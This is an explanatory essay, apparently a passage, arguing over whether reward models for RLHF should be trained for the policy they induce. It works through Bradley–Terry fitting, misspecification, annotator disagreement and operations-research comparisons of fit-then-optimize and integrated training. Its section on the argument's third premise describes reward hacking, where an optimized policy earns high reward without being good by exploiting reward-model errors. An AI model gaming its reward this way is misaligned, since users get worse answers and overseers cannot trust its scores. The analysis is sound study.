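# Should reward models be trained for the behavior they induce because they are always misspecified?

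## Two ways to train a reward model, and the argument for the second

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs, standing in for human judgment while developers optimize the system. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and an optimization procedure then changes the language model's behavior so that its answers score higher. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, alongside supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF dominates the part of post-training that deals with style and with preferences that are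 hard to write down.

Developers usually train a reward model to predict human choices, by finding the parameters that make the human comparisons they have collected most probable. They could instead choose the parameters based on the behavior that results from optimizing against the model. A reward model trained this way might predict human choices less well and still lead to better answers. The argument for this second method starts from the belief that no reward model can match human values exactly. If one could, the choice of method would hardly matter, since a perfect predictor of value is also a perfect target for optimization.

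The reasoning comes from research on decisions under uncertainty, where people had long fitted a forecast first and then planned around it. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) argued that because all models make errors, the final task should determine which errors to accept, though they granted that training a predictor for anything except accuracy looks odd. An ordinary count of a self-driving car's vision errors, for example, treats mistaking a pedestrian for a tree the same as mistaking a garbage can for a tree, although the first error is more dangerous. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) called the related problem in RLHF "objective mismatch". Developers train the reward model for one objective, train the language model for another, and evaluate the result by a third, assuming that progress on each carries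 over to the others.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers mostly collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. The running example in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) comes from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person's preference for the second answer is one data point.

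The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with a small one that outputs a single number. Write r_φ(q, y) for the score of response y to prompt q, where φ stands for all the adjustable parameters. To connect scores with comparisons, developers almost always assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

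The function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the one with the higher reward is preferred. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the differences stay the same.

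Fitting then proceeds by maximum likelihood. Let y⁺ be the response that the annotator preferred in each comparison and y⁻ the one that lost. Developers choose the φ that maximizes the average, over all comparisons in the data, of

log σ( r_φ(q, y⁺) − r_φ(q, y⁻) ).

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. The same text cautions that the formula is a local approximation to whatever the annotators were responding to, on the kind of responses they saw. Using it does not require believing that human values are literally a single number or that choices follow a logistic curve.

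A reward model fitted in this way is *prediction-trained*. The standard test of its quality also measures prediction, by checking how often the model ranks a new pair of responses the way people did. Lambert and Calandra say this accuracy usually peaks at 60–75%.

### From a score to behavior

A reward model affects behavior only through an *optimizer*, the procedure that turns its scores into a policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy that the optimizer produces from a given reward model is the *induced policy*.

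Best-of-n sampling is the simplest optimizer in common use. The language model writes n responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the response with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. Liu and colleagues note that a larger n produces more good responses, but also more responses that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let π_ref be the policy before this stage and π the policy that developers are looking for. They maximize

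average reward r_φ(q, y) under π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log( π(y | q) / π_ref(y | q) ) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a policy that moves far from its starting point tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

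This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | q) = π_ref(y | q) · exp( r_φ(q, y) / β ) / Z(q),

or π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) for short, where Z(q) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the policy on the right π_β. A line of algebra turns the whole objective into β log Z(q) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make it zero by setting π = π_β. Optimization thus reweights what the language model would have said anyway. If β is 0.5 and one response scores 1 point higher than another, the odds between them shift by a factor of e², about 7.4, in favor of the higher score. Real training only approximates this policy, typically with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization that move the language model in small steps. (Direct preference optimization, a popular method that fits the policy to the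 comparisons without a separate reward model, also rests on this formula.)

As β falls toward zero, or n grows without limit, both optimizers approach *full maximization*, where the system returns the highest-scoring response that π_ref can produce.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits an imperfect reward into a part that tracks whether people would really accept the output and a spurious part. Both parts end up in the formula's exponent, so optimization magnifies the spurious part too. In the paper's two-point example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward looked predictive during training.

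### Judging a reward model by its consequences

To compare the two ways of training, one needs a standard outside the reward model. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy, meaning how good its responses really are on average. The *decision class* Π is the set of policies among which the optimizer can choose. The *regret* of a policy is what it leaves on the table:

Regret(π) = (the highest V of any policy in Π) − V(π).

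Some papers include the KL penalty in the value. For example, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines V as expected true reward minus the penalty, so its best policy is the one the closed-form solution would give if the reward were correct.

A family of reward models is *misspecified* when no setting of φ reproduces the true values, up to constants that cannot be determined from comparisons. This differs from having too little data. More comparisons bring the fitted φ closer to the best-fitting one in the family, but if the family is misspecified, some error remains however many comparisons developers collect.

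The two ways of training have a simple form in operations research, the study of planning and allocation problems. A shop that orders stock before it knows the demand, for example, loses one amount on each unsold unit and another on each missed sale. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use the shop's sales records. Under estimate-then-optimize, or *fit-then-optimize*, the shop fits a probability distribution to past demand by maximum likelihood, then places the order that would be cheapest if that distribution were true. Under integrated estimation-optimization, or *integrated training*, it works out the order each candidate distribution would lead to and keeps the distribution whose order would have cost the least over the recorded days. Both methods produce the same kind of distribution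 and use the same ordering rule, and they differ only in how they judge the fit.

Prediction-trained reward models correspond to fit-then-optimize. Developers find the φ with the highest likelihood and hand r_φ to the optimizer. *Decision-aware training* carries the integrated method over to reward models:

choose φ to minimize Regret( Opt(r_φ) ),

where Opt(r_φ) is the policy that the optimizer induces from r_φ. Since the best value in Π is a fixed number, this is the same as maximizing V( Opt(r_φ) ). The measure of true value that does the judging here is the *outer objective*. Two features of the formula matter later. The optimizer appears inside it, so the φ it selects is the best one for that optimizer and that decision class. And somebody has to supply V. The shop knows its costs and eventually sees the demand, whereas nobody has a record of the true value of a language model's answers.

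### Four responses and one parameter

A small case shows the two methods coming apart. Take one prompt with four possible responses. Each response has a single feature x, which could be something like length, and a true value:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| True value | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The reward model is r = θx, with one parameter θ. It is misspecified because its scores can only rise or fall steadily with x, while the true value goes down, up and down again.

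Suppose annotators compare all six pairs equally often and without limit, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true values as rewards. The best-fitting θ then has the same sign as the slope of the log-likelihood at θ = 0, where the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each pair contributes its difference in x times (p − 1/2) to this slope, where p is the probability that annotators prefer the response with the higher x.

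| Pair (values of x) | Difference in x | Share preferring the higher x | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 1 | 0.269 | −0.231 |
| 2 against 0 | 2 | 0.731 | +0.462 |
| 3 against 0 | 3 | 0.450 | −0.150 |
| 2 against 1 | 1 | 0.881 | +0.381 |
| 3 against 1 | 2 | 0.690 | +0.380 |
| 3 against 2 | 1 | 0.231 | −0.269 |

The contributions add up to about +0.57. The log-likelihood is concave in θ and has a single peak, so a positive slope at zero means the peak is at a positive θ, about 0.12. Every negative θ therefore predicts people's choices worse than a coin toss would.

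Suppose the optimizer fully maximizes the model's score over the four responses. If θ is positive, it picks x = 3, which is worth 0.8. If θ is negative, it picks x = 0, which is worth 1. No model in this family leads it to the best response, x = 2, because a straight line never peaks in the middle. The prediction-trained model, whose θ is positive, therefore has a regret of 1.2, and a model with negative θ has a regret of 1. More data would not reduce either figure. Regret caused by misspecification alone is the *residual regret* of a training method (κ), and the difference in residual regret between the two methods, here 0.2, is the *method gap* (δ). The prediction-trained model does worse than choosing a response at random, which would be worth 0.95 on average.

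This happens because the likelihood includes comparisons that are irrelevant to the final choice. Full maximization depends only on the sign of θ, which determines whether the model returns x = 3 or x = 0. People are nearly indifferent between those two, with 45% preferring x = 3, so that pair pulls θ only weakly toward the negative side. The likelihood adds up all six pairs, and the strong preferences for x = 2 over x = 1 and over x = 0 outweigh that pull, even though the model can never return x = 2. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) describes the general pattern. When every available model must be wrong somewhere, training for prediction tends to push the errors into rare cases, while training for decisions pushes them into cases where a wrong choice does little harm.

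Prediction is only slightly worse here. The fitted model has an average log loss (the negative log-likelihood per comparison) of 0.688, compared with 0.693 for coin tossing and 0.710 for the mirror-image model with θ at −0.12. Both the fitted and mirror-image models rank three of the six pairs correctly, so accuracy alone, a cruder measure, gives no reason to choose between them.

### The argument, premise by premise

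The general argument for decision-aware training has three premises.

1. Every reward model is misspecified relative to human values.
2. When a family of reward models is misspecified, the parameters that predict best and the parameters that induce the best behavior generally differ, and with unlimited data the parameters chosen for behavior leave no more regret.
3. Reward learning meets the conditions under which premise 2 holds.

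Therefore, developers should train reward models for the behavior they induce.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defends Premise 1 without reservation, arguing that misspecification is inevitable because nobody can capture developers' intent or human preferences perfectly in a formal objective. One objection is that "every" is a strong word, and a large neural network may come close enough to the truth that the remaining error doesn't matter. How close it comes is important because it can change which method is better. Elmachtoub and colleagues find that fit-then-optimize can be better when the model family is nearly right and data are limited.

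One claim in premise 2 is true almost by definition. With unlimited data and an outer objective that measures true value, decision-aware training picks the φ with the least regret in the whole family, so the prediction-trained φ, which belongs to that family, cannot do better. The claim that the two generally differ is more substantive. It fits experience in operations research, where better predictions do not generally bring better decisions, as Mo Liu (2026) observes in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*. The theorems behind it also cover finite data. But the two methods tie whenever the prediction-trained model's errors leave the induced policy as good as any the family can produce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified class of policies that some reward errors have a negligible effect on training, and that others even speed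 up the gain in true reward. If most errors in practice are harmless, the method gap is small and premise 2, though correct, gives developers little reason to change what they do.

Premise 3 extends the argument from shops and stock to language models, and Liu and colleagues give good reason to take it seriously. They analyze reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without being good, as decision-making under misspecification. They write the true value as the learned reward plus an error term and observe that a small average error on the collected comparisons offers little protection, because the optimizer's result depends on the error at the response it picks. Once training has changed the language model, that response may be of a kind no annotator ever saw.

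The first of two objections to premise 2 is that developers may reuse a reward model. They may apply it to several language models, or use it first for best-of-n sampling and then for reinforcement learning. The premise's guarantee holds only for a fixed decision class and a fixed optimizer, and in the four-response case it depends on having exactly those four responses and on full maximization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that works well for one language model can make training very slow for another. It is not obvious whether this counts against decision-aware training or in its favor, since a prediction-trained model has the same problem.

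The other objection is that decision-aware training requires information about V. Whoever picked a negative θ in the four-response case had to know that x = 0 is worth more than x = 3, and anyone who knows the true values of all four responses can return x = 2 without a reward model. Decision-aware training is useful only if developers can estimate an induced policy's value well enough to choose between reward models, but doing so takes too many resources for them to optimize the estimate directly.

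## Whether reward models are certain to be misspecified

Premise 1 covers several failures. The family of functions that developers search may be too simple to express the true reward. The formula that connects rewards to labels, usually Bradley–Terry, may be wrong. Developers may fit a single score to labels from people who disagree. And human values may not form a single reward function, in which case a reward model has nothing exact to match.

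Misspecification is a separate problem from noise and a shortage of data. Bradley–Terry already allows for annotators' occasional mistakes, and more labels ease both of those problems. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) isolate misspecification by considering only the limit of infinite data. They posit a true reward, a real process by which people turn it into behavior, and an algorithm that assumes some such process. The algorithm is misspecified if the assumed process differs from the real one. Systematic errors, such as a habit of favoring long answers, remain even with infinite data, so they count as misspecification rather than noise.

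Strictly, a family of reward functions is "misspecified" only if it is too simple to contain the true reward. When the formula is false or annotators disagree, the family may well contain the true reward, but maximum likelihood selects a different one no matter how many labels developers collect. Premise 1 is most plausible if the term covers both the reward function and the assumed account of how people produce labels.

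### What a large network can express

Unlike the straight line in the four-response case, a neural network can peak wherever the true reward does. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that under certain conditions a network's errors in predicting preferences shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate. They assume that choices follow Bradley–Terry and that the true reward is a smooth function of a response's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. The main reply to premise 1 is that, with a large enough network, developers can make the error from the model's inability to fit the true reward as small as they like.

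The reply has limits. If two responses differ in value but share an embedding, or if value depends on something missing from the input, such as who is asking, no network can tell the cases apart. The guarantee is also weak when embeddings are long. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound that Sun and colleagues derive shrinks like n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and s is a measure of smoothness. With s = 4 and d = 100, halving the bound requires about 67 million (2²⁶) times as many comparisons. Language models' embeddings are often longer still, with thousands of entries. Real rewards presumably have more structure than the worst case that the bound covers. Even so, using a bigger network to reduce misspecification partly replaces that problem with a shortage of data.

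Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model need not be exact. The best response depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same response under best-of-n sampling or full maximization. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of reward differences, which enter its solution as exponents, so a transformation that stretches some differences more than others changes the policy.

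### Whether people choose as Bradley–Terry assumes

One derivation of the formula assumes that each annotator perceives a response's value plus a personal bias and picks whichever response seems better. Bradley–Terry follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. A Gaussian distribution gives a very similar curve, so the exact shape matters less than the assumption of equal spread. With equal spread, the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. For ten responses, nine score differences must determine all 45 pairwise preference rates.

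*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry can represent a set of preferences if and only if each response has a positive number h such that, for every pair that people compare, the odds of y beating y′ equal h(y)/h(y′). Developers can guarantee this by independently drawing all the winners from one generator and all the losers from another, but ordinary human comparisons may not satisfy it. When the condition fails, maximum likelihood converges to the nearest available model in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the fitted reward depends partly on which comparisons developers chose to collect.

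The best measurements of the misfit come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) used 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models to measure how much of the variation in log-odds is cyclic and so can't be reproduced by any set of scores. The cyclic share was 4.2%. In simulations where Bradley–Terry was true, sampling noise produced a share of 2.5% on average, and a share of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time. So a single score per model is wrong, but not by much. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison (a fair coin toss carries one bit), or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. Counting ties as half wins weakens the evidence for cycles to p = 0.06.

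In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used far more data, 1.8 million Arena votes, and traced some of the misfit to comparisons between versions of the same model. These were 1.37 times as lopsided as Bradley–Terry predicts, measured in log-odds and relative to unrelated models, so a predicted 70% win rate becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more reliably, while a choice between unrelated models is more a matter of taste. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order.

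Xing prefers a different explanation, in which voters may overlook a difference that takes effort to check, such as a subtle factual error. An even split can then hide a large gap in value. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should make hard-to-distinguish pairs look less decisive, but near-copies look more decisive. Xing and Bakshi's group agree on the misfit, but its cause is unsettled.

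Neither result is directly about reward models. The Arena gives each language model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, and Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that their result extends to reward models. The hypothesis is reasonable because training pairs often contain two answers from the same language model, which are about as close to near-copies as answers get. It is hard to check because a typical response appears in just one comparison, and a cycle needs at least three comparisons. Developers also use language models as annotators, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that every model tested made cyclic choices beyond what sampling noise can explain, on every dataset.

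Some developers treat cycles as mistakes. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an openly released family of reward models, corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting a model its developers checked against human-verified data. This removes noise if the cycles come from carelessness. But if they come from people weighing different qualities in different comparisons, the changes make the data fit Bradley–Terry better even though it still describes people no more accurately.

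The formula is also a special case of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nobody will realistically build a model of human behavior free of misspecification, though their 2023 paper allowed a possible exception for narrow domains. In data that Xing reanalyzed, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of their choice curves varied by a factor of six, so a single logistic curve does not fit all of them even on this simple perceptual task.

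### One score for people who disagree

Annotators often disagree, mostly for reasons other than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Setting aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, when two language models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other 53, and annotators split over which response was better. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these labels favored one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

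A two-group case shows how one score can go wrong. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of value, and 40% prefer B by 3 units. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes, and the fitted rewards satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

The average value of A minus the average value of B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

An optimizer that fully maximizes the fitted reward returns A, although B is worth 0.6 more on average. More votes would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. The fitted model also predicts the votes perfectly, so testing its predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem.

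The reversal depends on how consistently people choose the option they prefer. If each person instead chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own values, the larger group picks A 73% of the time and the smaller group 5% of the time. A then gets only 46% of the votes, so B's fitted reward is 0.17 higher. People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their error rate reflects how much they care. A has the higher fitted reward again once members of the larger group choose it more than about 83% of the time.

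The case also assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's and that the average is the right target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) defines the target as the average reward over users. Someone who thinks the majority should prevail would call A the right answer and see no error. So a single score can be correct even when people disagree, but which score is correct depends on how one chooses to combine their preferences, and anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry model makes that choice implicitly.

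Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identify the implicit choice in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When developers pool labels from people with different values and compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. In their illustration, a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly high-income students to leave out a grant for low-income students, because the many students who find the information slightly annoying outnumber the few who would benefit greatly. They also prove that if people's values scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every response, the fitted order matches the order of average values under mild conditions. When the scatter is lopsided, as in the 60/40 case, no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover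 that order.

Their experiment gives some idea of the practical effect. They used a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the reward model's input did not indicate which standard applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the pooled labels. The harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness, though, so part of that increase comes from using a single score for both standards.

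The loss can persist even when every individual follows Bradley–Terry exactly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best achievable average value with the average value a training method achieves in the worst case. Suppose values range from 0 to 1, and a person who rates one response 1 and another 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, then for every method there is some population in which the best policy's average value is about 2.5 times what the method achieves, however many people are sampled. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than the best alternative studied in the paper. These are worst cases, and the loss in actual populations may be much smaller.

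A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no individual's do. Suppose one person ranks three responses A > B > C, another ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this old voting paradox to show that people with consistent individual preferences can have group preferences that no reward model can represent.

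### Whether values form a single scale

A deeper objection applies even to one person with unlimited time to think. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that some values have no common measure. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. If the options were equal, adding a hundred dollars to one would make the person prefer it, but for many people it would not. Numerical scores cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality and mercy cannot all be ranked on one scale. On that view, there are no correct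 weights for further research to find.

Standard preference data would not reveal the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that annotators generally have to choose between two responses and cannot mark them as incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that behavior alone rarely distinguishes incomparable options from equal ones, or from options the person is unsure about.

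Defenders of reward functions can appeal to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that preferences can be represented numerically if they satisfy certain axioms. One of these axioms is completeness, which says that a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Critics deny that human preferences are complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. They still accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Much of what annotators compare is probably like this. For example, annotators don't have to weigh liberty against mercy to decide whether a chatbot should name South Africa's current president or a former one.

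This objection supports premise 1 but creates a problem for the rest of the argument for decision-aware training. Regret is the difference between two true values, so both must be on a single scale. If value has no single scale, the outer objective V is also an approximation, and so is any claim that one training method leaves less regret than another. Advocates of decision-aware training would do better to base premise 1 on the other failures and treat V as a workable summary of value.

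### How large the error is

Premise 1 is hard to dispute if it means only that a reward model's error is not exactly zero. A model that is off by a thousandth of a point on a few responses is misspecified in this sense, but its error would rarely change what an optimizer returns. The error gives developers a reason to change their training only if it is large enough to matter, and a model's fit to the labels is a poor guide to whether it is.

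Xing constructs a case with three responses, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. People notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other differences. In one version, 52% prefer A to B, 52% prefer A to C and 60% prefer B to C. Most people prefer the better response in every pair, yet the fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks B above A because B's large margin over C outweighs A's two small margins. The table compares this case with the others. Misfit is the information lost per comparison when the best-fitting scores are used instead of the true preference rates (or the observed rates, for the Arena). Regret is calculated assuming the fitted reward is fully maximized.

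| Case | Misfit (bits per comparison) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Four responses, one parameter | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Arena votes (Xing) | 0.0034 | unknown |
| Three responses, uneven attention | 0.0032 | 1 |
| 60/40 split | 0 | 0.6 |

The four-response model fits about fifty times worse than the Arena scores do, but this does not show that real misspecification is mild. The three-response case has roughly the Arena's misfit and still returns a response worth half as much as the best one, and the 60/40 case has no misfit at all. Xing chose the three-response numbers to produce a reversal, and nobody knows how common such patterns are in real preference data. The arguments for premise 1 do not establish how much true value the induced policy loses to misspecification compared with what it would lose anyway to noise and limited data, and the case for decision-aware training depends on that comparison.

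## When integrated training beats fitting first and optimizing afterwards

Operations researchers have compared the regret from misspecification with the regret from limited data. They study problems where the planner eventually sees how each decision turned out, which developers of reward models do not. Integrated training never does worse with unlimited data, as premise 2 states, but fitting first and optimizing afterwards does better when the model family is right and data are limited. When the family is slightly wrong, which method does better depends on how large the misspecification is relative to sampling noise.

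### What each method converges to

Let w be a decision, such as how much a shop orders, and let C(w) be its expected true cost, where cost is the negative of value. The regret of w is C(w) − C(w*), where w* is the available decision with the lowest expected true cost. Each setting of a model's parameters θ gives a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, such as demand. Let w(θ) be the decision that would have the lowest expected cost if that distribution were true. Both methods choose θ and then take the decision w(θ).

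As data accumulate, maximum likelihood settles on

θ^KL = the θ with the highest expected log-likelihood under the true distribution.

The superscript is a reminder that this θ is also the closest to the truth in KL divergence. Integrated training settles on

θ* = the θ with the lowest C(w(θ)).

The residual regrets of the two methods are

κ_fit = C(w(θ^KL)) − C(w*) and κ_int = C(w(θ*)) − C(w*),

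and the method gap is δ = κ_fit − κ_int.

The gap cannot be negative, because θ* is defined as the best θ in the family. This holds for any likelihood, costs or truth, so we can't infer from it that the gap is large, or even above zero.

In the four-response case, θ^KL is about 0.12 and θ* can be any negative number. This case has κ_fit = 1.2, κ_int = 1.0 and δ = 0.2.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, add sample average approximation (SAA), a method that uses no model. The shop places the order that would have cost least over the recorded days. As the data grow, the average recorded cost of every order approaches its true expected cost, so SAA's residual regret is zero. With unlimited data and a misspecified family, SAA therefore does at least as well as integrated training, which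 does at least as well as fit-then-optimize.

SAA has trouble when the right decision depends on context, as a shop's order may depend on the weather and a language model's answer depends on the prompt. If every recorded context is different, SAA can pick whatever would have been best in each one, which gives no guidance for a new context. To generalize from the data, the planner then needs a model or some other restriction on how decisions may vary with context.

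### How much integrated training can recover

Two problems from Elmachtoub and colleagues' experiments show how much δ can vary. One is the shop's choice of how much to order, which operations researchers call the newsvendor problem. In their version, the shop stocks five products, each unsold unit costs 1 and each missed sale costs 5. True demand for product j is normal with mean 3j and standard deviation 1. The misspecified model has mean jθ, which is correct when θ = 3, but its standard deviations are fixed at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both training methods can change only θ.

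At these costs, the order with the lowest expected cost is the mean plus 0.97 standard deviations, a level that demand stays below five times in six. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the true value of θ, 3, but the shop still orders too much of the first four products because their standard deviations are wrong. For product 1, the excess is 3.9 units. Direct calculation gives an expected cost of 7.5 for the best orders and a residual regret, κ_fit, of 7.6 for maximum likelihood. Integrated training lowers θ to about 2.85, which reduces every order and lowers the residual regret to 6.8. The improvement of 0.8 is small because adjusting one number cannot correct four wrong standard deviations. SAA has no residual regret and does far better than either method.

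In the portfolio problem, an investor divides money between two assets and wants a high return with little risk, so the cost is 0.7 times the variance of the return minus its expected value. The true mean returns are 12 and 15, with standard deviations of 3 and 6. The misspecified model swaps the standard deviations and treats the two mean returns as free parameters. Maximum likelihood finds the correct means, but because the standard deviations are swapped, the investor puts 85% of the money into the riskier asset, when 25% would be best. The residual regret is 11.3.

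Integrated training removes all of it. It sets the mean returns to about 21 and −13, errors that exactly offset the swapped standard deviations. The investor ends up with the best portfolio but an absurd forecast, in which the asset with the higher true return loses money on average.

So δ depends on whether the trainable parameters can compensate for what the model gets wrong. A large neural network has many such parameters, so in this respect it is more like the portfolio than the newsvendor. But the parameters that lead to the best decision may be useless for anything else, including a different decision. In the portfolio example, the same forecast would badly mislead someone choosing between two other assets.

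### When the model family is right

If the family contains the true distribution, then θ^KL and θ* both equal the true parameter θ₀. All three methods then have zero residual regret and differ only in their regret on finite data. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that each method's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points. When they compare the distributions of n times the regret, fit-then-optimize is best and SAA is worst, the reverse of the order under misspecification.

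They prove this in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. For every threshold, regret is no more likely to exceed it under fit-then-optimize than under integrated training. This is stronger than having a lower average regret. A planner who cares mostly about avoiding disasters and one who cares only about the mean would both prefer to fit first.

The reason is the efficiency of maximum likelihood. At the cheapest decision the cost curve is flat, so a small error in θ adds a cost that grows with the square of the error:

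regret ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ₀),

where θ̂ is the estimate and H is the curvature of the true cost at θ₀. Both methods face the same H. The only difference is how widely their estimates scatter around θ₀, and the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, implies that in large samples maximum likelihood scatters least.

Integrated training produces more variable estimates because it uses less of the information in the data. In the newsvendor problem, the effect of a slightly larger order on a day's cost depends only on whether demand exceeded the order, so days when demand fell one unit short and three units short of the order affect the estimate equally. Maximum likelihood uses the actual amounts. SAA uses even less of the information than integrated training, since it sets each product's order separately and ignores that all five demands depend on a single θ. If the five-product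 model has the correct standard deviations, the expected regret in large samples is about 0.75/n for fit-then-optimize, 1.67/n for integrated training and 8.34/n for SAA.

The theorem concerns large samples, but the same order appeared in experiments with small ones. Elmachtoub and colleagues ran the five-product and portfolio problems with 10 to 50 data points. They also added a limit of 40 units on the shop's total order, and tried a single-product version in which demand depended on two observed features. Fit-then-optimize had the lowest regret and SAA the highest whenever the model was right, and the order reversed whenever it was wrong. The version with features is the most relevant to reward models, which score responses to prompts. The theorem ranking fit-then-optimize above integrated training also covers such problems.

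The theorem's assumptions fit reward models less well. They include a unique best θ and, in the basic version without features, no more parameters than the decision has dimensions. Many settings of a large network's parameters give identical scores, so the best setting is not unique. Elmachtoub and colleagues also caution that a correct family may need so many parameters that its estimates are very noisy. A smaller, misspecified family can then give better decisions.

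### The jump at the edge of misspecification

Oddly, the results for correct and misspecified families together imply that a change in the model too small to notice can reverse the choice of method. Suppose the true standard deviation of demand is 1. If the model's is also 1, the theorem for correct families supports fit-then-optimize. If the model's is 1.0001, the family is misspecified, and the other theorem supports integrated training whenever δ is positive.

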